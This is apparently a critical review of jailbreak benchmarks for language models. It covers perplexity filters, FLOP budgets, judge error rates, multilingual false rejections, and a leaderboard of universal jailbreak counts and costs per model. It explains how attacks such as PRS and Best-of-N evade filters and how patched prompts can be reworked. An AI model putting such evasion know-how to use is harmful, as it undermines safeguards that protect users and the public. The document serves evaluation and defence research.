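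The evidence for this explanation is thin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used adversarial prompts in safety training, together with similar "borderline" prompts that help the model tell safe requests from unsafe ones. But the explanation also requires that the adversarial prompts contained many rare tokens. Boreiko and colleagues also cite *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), in which researchers trained a model on generated attacks and cut the success rate of such attacks from 92% to 0.3%, as judged by GPT-4. But that model was Llama 2 7B, not Llama 3.1, and a language model wrote the attacks, so they probably contained few rare tokens.

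Other results in the 2024 version don't fit well either. The filter made PRS less successful against both Llama 3.2 models but slightly more successful against Vicuna, which has no safety training that could explain the increase. The version also includes an eleventh model, R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained specifically to refuse requests with GCG strings attached. That training protected R2D2 much less against attacks unlike GCG. On HarmBench's standard requests, GCG never succeeded against it, while PAIR succeeded 57.5% of the time. When the filter made GCG use more common tokens, its success rate against R2D2 rose only from 1% to 3%. It should have risen much more if R2D2 had simply learned to refuse requests containing rare tokens.

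## Do fluency and computation measure what matters?

Shared rules make attacks comparable, but the comparison is only useful if the rules restrict something that attackers or defenders care about. The perplexity limit should exclude text that stands out from ordinary prompts, and the FLOP count should measure how much effort an attack takes. Both do so only roughly, and the success rate depends on a judge that makes mistakes.

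### Nonsense that passes and typos that may not

A string that passes the bigram filter can still be gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues also scored their PRS strings with Llama 2 7B, and found that adapting the attack to the bigram filter lowered the median perplexity from 784,487 to 56,338. Guessing every token at random from Llama 2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000, so Llama 2 predicted even the adapted strings worse than random guessing would have.

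On ordinary text, bigram perplexity and Llama 2 perplexity rise and fall together, and the bigram score is usually higher. Boreiko and colleagues therefore call the bigram score an empirical upper bound on Llama 2's perplexity. They exclude adapted attacks from this claim, though it matters most for them. Adapted attacks stay below the filter's limit of 38,276 under the bigram model but typically score well above it under Llama 2.

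However, a better language model would not necessarily make a better filter. PRS did just as well against the self-perplexity filter. Both filters passed 99.9% of ordinary text, and a limit that lenient can also let odd text through, whichever model computes the score.

Perplexity can also be too strict. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks* (2024), one added letter raised perplexity from 136.60 to 1,044.97, though a person would hardly notice the typo. The bigram filter probably allows most single typos, because it permits two very strange pairs in any eight tokens. A tighter limit would reject more of them and handicap attacks such as Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request's spelling but leaves it readable.

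Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaLLM*, doubt that such limits suit language models, because a realistic attacker can write almost anything. This is a good argument against an l_p ball for text, but a weaker one against a limit that a company could enforce. Boreiko and colleagues point out that NVIDIA recommends perplexity checks for chatbots in commercial use. If few companies adopt such checks, the limit mostly handicaps attacks that would work in practice.

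### Languages other than English

Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 harmful requests into twelve languages and counted how many the filter rejected with no attack added. In English it rejected one request, or 0.3%.

| Latin alphabet | Rejected | Other scripts | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Korean | 0% |
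| Czech | 51.7% | Chinese | 0% |
| French | 37.7% | | |
| German | 29.0% | | |
| Spanish | 26.3% | | |
| Turkish | 17.3% | | |

They conclude that the filter works well in other languages on average, but less well in those with complex morphology, where a word can take many forms. The average rejection rate was 41.8% for the six languages they class as complex and 15.5% for the six they class as simple. They attribute part of the problem to tokenisers designed for English, which can make other languages harder to model, and recommend more balanced training data for future benchmarks.

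Script fits the results better than morphology does. Every language in the Latin alphabet except English has a rejection rate above 17%, and no other language has one above 1%. Morphology does not explain the results very well, since Russian, in the complex group, has a rate of 1%, while French, in the simple group, has a rate of 37.7%.

The bigram counts may explain this. A tokeniser designed for English splits a Finnish word into short fragments that also occur in English, often billions of times. The corpus therefore has plenty of data on what normally follows each fragment, and the Finnish continuation gets a very low probability. Tokens for Chinese or Korean characters are much rarer in a mostly English corpus, and they mostly occur next to one another.

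The zeros may therefore mean that the filter has too little data to reject text, not that it recognises good Chinese. If a token never occurs in the corpus, add-one smoothing gives every possible next token a probability of 1/32,000, so a window of such tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000 and pass. Translated requests can reveal false alarms but not whether the filter catches gibberish. A simple check would be to shuffle the characters of the Chinese requests and see whether the filter still accepts them.

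Boreiko and colleagues compared attacks only in English, where this matters little. But a comparison in French would disqualify more than a third of the requests before anyone attacked the model.

### Prompts that cost nothing

FLOPs measure only the computation in a particular run. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who looks up a finished jailbreak online uses none. They add that PRS and AutoDAN start from prepared text, so FLOPs leave out part of the effort behind these attacks. But they argue that companies are likely to patch such prompts in newer models, so the attacks soon stop working.

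In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) partly support this reply. They expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. But they found that the underlying technique often still works in a new prompt, and they built most of their own attacks this way. An attacker can therefore reuse most of the earlier work even after a company has blocked the original prompt.

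PRS, which adds a new string to a ready-made template, is a counterexample to the idea that developers quickly patch known attacks. Its inventors published it in April 2024, and the adapted attack still succeeded on 96% of requests against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released that July.

The uncounted work of preparing a template matters less the more often an attacker reuses it. Suppose preparing a template took 10^18 FLOPs. Spread over 300 requests, this adds about 3.3×10^15 FLOPs to each, less than a tenth of the median that PRS used against Llama 2 7B without a filter. For a single request, the preparation would take about 30 times as much computation as the attack. FLOP counts also don't include the time a person spends writing a template by hand.

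### How often the judge is wrong

Boreiko and colleagues checked several judges against human labels. Two members of the team independently labelled 2,000 answers from four models without knowing which attack or model had produced each one.

| Judge | Accuracy | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge (used in the main experiment) | 92% | 4% | 18% |
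| Llama 3 70B with their own prompt | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B with JailbreakBench's prompt | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| LlamaGuard 7B | 77% | 8% | 52% |

The judge model missed 42% of harmful answers with JailbreakBench's prompt, but only 6% when Boreiko and colleagues gave it a list of the kinds of content to treat as harmful. The higher miss rate may help explain why GCG's success rate is so much lower in JailbreakBench than in HarmBench.

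Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors affect a success rate. If α is the true rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. For HarmBench's judge these are 0.82 and 0.04, so the measured rate should lie between 4% and 82%. A true rate of 90% would appear as about 74%.

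Some published results fall outside this range. The original PRS averaged 89%, and adapted AutoDAN scored 0% against Llama 2 7B. The judge's error rates must therefore differ between attacks or models, but Boreiko and colleagues report only combined figures.

Boreiko and colleagues also judged PRS's strings at ten points during the search and counted a success at any of them. They describe no such repeated check for GCG. If the judge had an independent 4% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, ten harmless answers would produce at least one false success 34% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar answers. Even a 34% rate of false successes would leave PRS well ahead of GCG.

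*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) contains much worse figures for the same judge. Researchers in Munich and Montreal collected human labels for 6,642 answers to 100 HarmBench requests, using four models and five kinds of attack. Human raters considered only 1,437 answers harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages). The researchers then tested four judges on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to unaltered requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time when the answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% when they came from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

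The researchers attribute the poor results to differences between these answers and the ones developers usually use to validate judges. But the test was also unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. If an attack produces 1,000 answers and the first judge flags 100, a second judge that is right about the other 900 but only half of the flagged ones would be 95% accurate overall and 50% accurate in this test. The 92% that Boreiko and colleagues found and the near-chance results can therefore both be correct.

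The hard cases still matter because an attack's measured success rate depends on how the judge labels them. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. It ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, so it can only lower the rate.

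### When success rates are comparable at all

Chouldechova and colleagues say that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and do so accurately. The first condition fails if one attack gets many more tries than another. In their example, an earlier study reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. But Generation Exploitation was allowed 392 answers per request and GCG only one. If each answer had just a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 answers would be harmful 98% of the time.

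They also found that repeated sampling could often produce harmful answers without any jailbreak. When they sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request from Llama 2 7B with high randomness, at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% on this model for PRS, the strongest of its 17 attacks. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using dating apps), so 83% overstates the danger. The result is still a good reason to compare every attack with simple repetition.

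Boreiko and colleagues avoided part of this problem by turning off randomness in the attacked model's answers to PRS, so the attack could not succeed through a lucky sample. But their rules do not fix how many strings an attack may submit for judging. A common limit would be easy to add and would make the success rates more comparable.

The second condition is harder to meet, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that "standardization of the experimental setup is not enough". Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge flags 90% of one model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, but 76% and 16% of the other's, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The models would seem to differ in safety even though only the judge's errors differ. The same can happen with two attacks on one model, since the judge may make more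 errors on an attack that produces strange answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues want a threat model to define what the attacker may do, what counts as success, and which harmful requests the results should represent. Boreiko and colleagues define the attacker precisely but take the requests and the judge from HarmBench. Their perplexity limit therefore addresses only part of what makes two success rates comparable.

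### Comparisons since 2025

Later projects have paid more attention to computation than to fluency. AdversariaLLM, a software toolbox by Beyer and colleagues, has common versions of 12 attacks and records the queries, running time and FLOPs for each one. Beyer and colleagues cite Boreiko and colleagues for the FLOP count but did not adopt their bigram limit. They also record the computation used to find a prompt separately from the computation used to sample answers to it, because GCG uses most of its computation to find prompts, while Best-of-N uses most of its computation to sample answers.

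Boreiko and colleagues also found that correcting errors in how earlier software divided text into tokens and formatted it for the model raised success rates by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack and the same requests. Some earlier programs had accepted token sequences that no typed text could produce. An evaluator could follow every rule they propose and still get a different result because of such details in the code.

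*SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a machine-readable profile, in which researchers declare their assumptions, instead of a single set of limits. The profile can state how far the attacker must avoid detection and the attacker's budget in tokens, computation, time or money. This accommodates many kinds of attacker, but two attacks with different profiles are still not directly comparable. Under this approach, fluency matters only if the assumed defender looks for unnatural text.

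The AI Security Leaderboard, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares the safeguards of different companies' models instead of ranking attacks. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 mostly public techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 using an experienced tester's choices. They ran these attacks against four leading models in the summer of 2026. They call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

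| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |

The leaderboard has no fluency limit or FLOP count, and Timm and colleagues do not cite Boreiko and colleagues. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that search against a live model, such as GCG, because these needed too much compute to run at this scale. The leaderboard therefore mainly tests prepared prompts that require almost no FLOPs.

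Dollars are a practical unit for measuring attacks on commercial models. The FLOP formula requires the number of parameters, which companies often keep secret, while anyone can look up the price of a query. But if a company halved its prices, its model would seem half as secure without any change to its safeguards. The price of queries also doesn't account for the attacker's expertise. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones.

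The estimate also depends on the assumed search strategy. Timm and colleagues estimate that confirming a universal jailbreak takes 103 attempts, so they also modelled an attacker who first tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops those that fail on more than half. If a tenth of the candidates passed this test, the average would be 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts per candidate. For chemical weapons, they estimate that breaking Grok 4.5 costs $102 with this test and $719 without it. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried.

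FAR.AI's announcement is less careful than the technical report. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the cost for Grok's weakest area, cyberattacks, as $24, which is the average spending per jailbreak found. The report's fuller estimate, which allows for near-duplicates and the cost of confirmation, is $206. By that estimate, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok failed. The announcement also describes a $58 attack that worked in every area, but the report records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

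The announcement calls the test conditions identical, which is nearly true. The attacks and requests were the same, but in the first round Claude and GPT used a medium reasoning setting while Grok and Gemini used a high one. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so this difference should have worked against Claude and GPT, the two models that did best. Gemini also had a much lower limit on answer length, though this cut off fewer than 0.1% of its answers.

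The judging has a more serious gap. On 600 answers labelled by people, the automated judges agreed with the human labels 89% of the time but missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues argue that this does not affect the comparison between models because the error rates were similar. The rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Grok 4.3, but the sample contained no confirmed jailbreaks from Claude or GPT, the two model families that came out best, so the judges' miss rate for those two is unknown.
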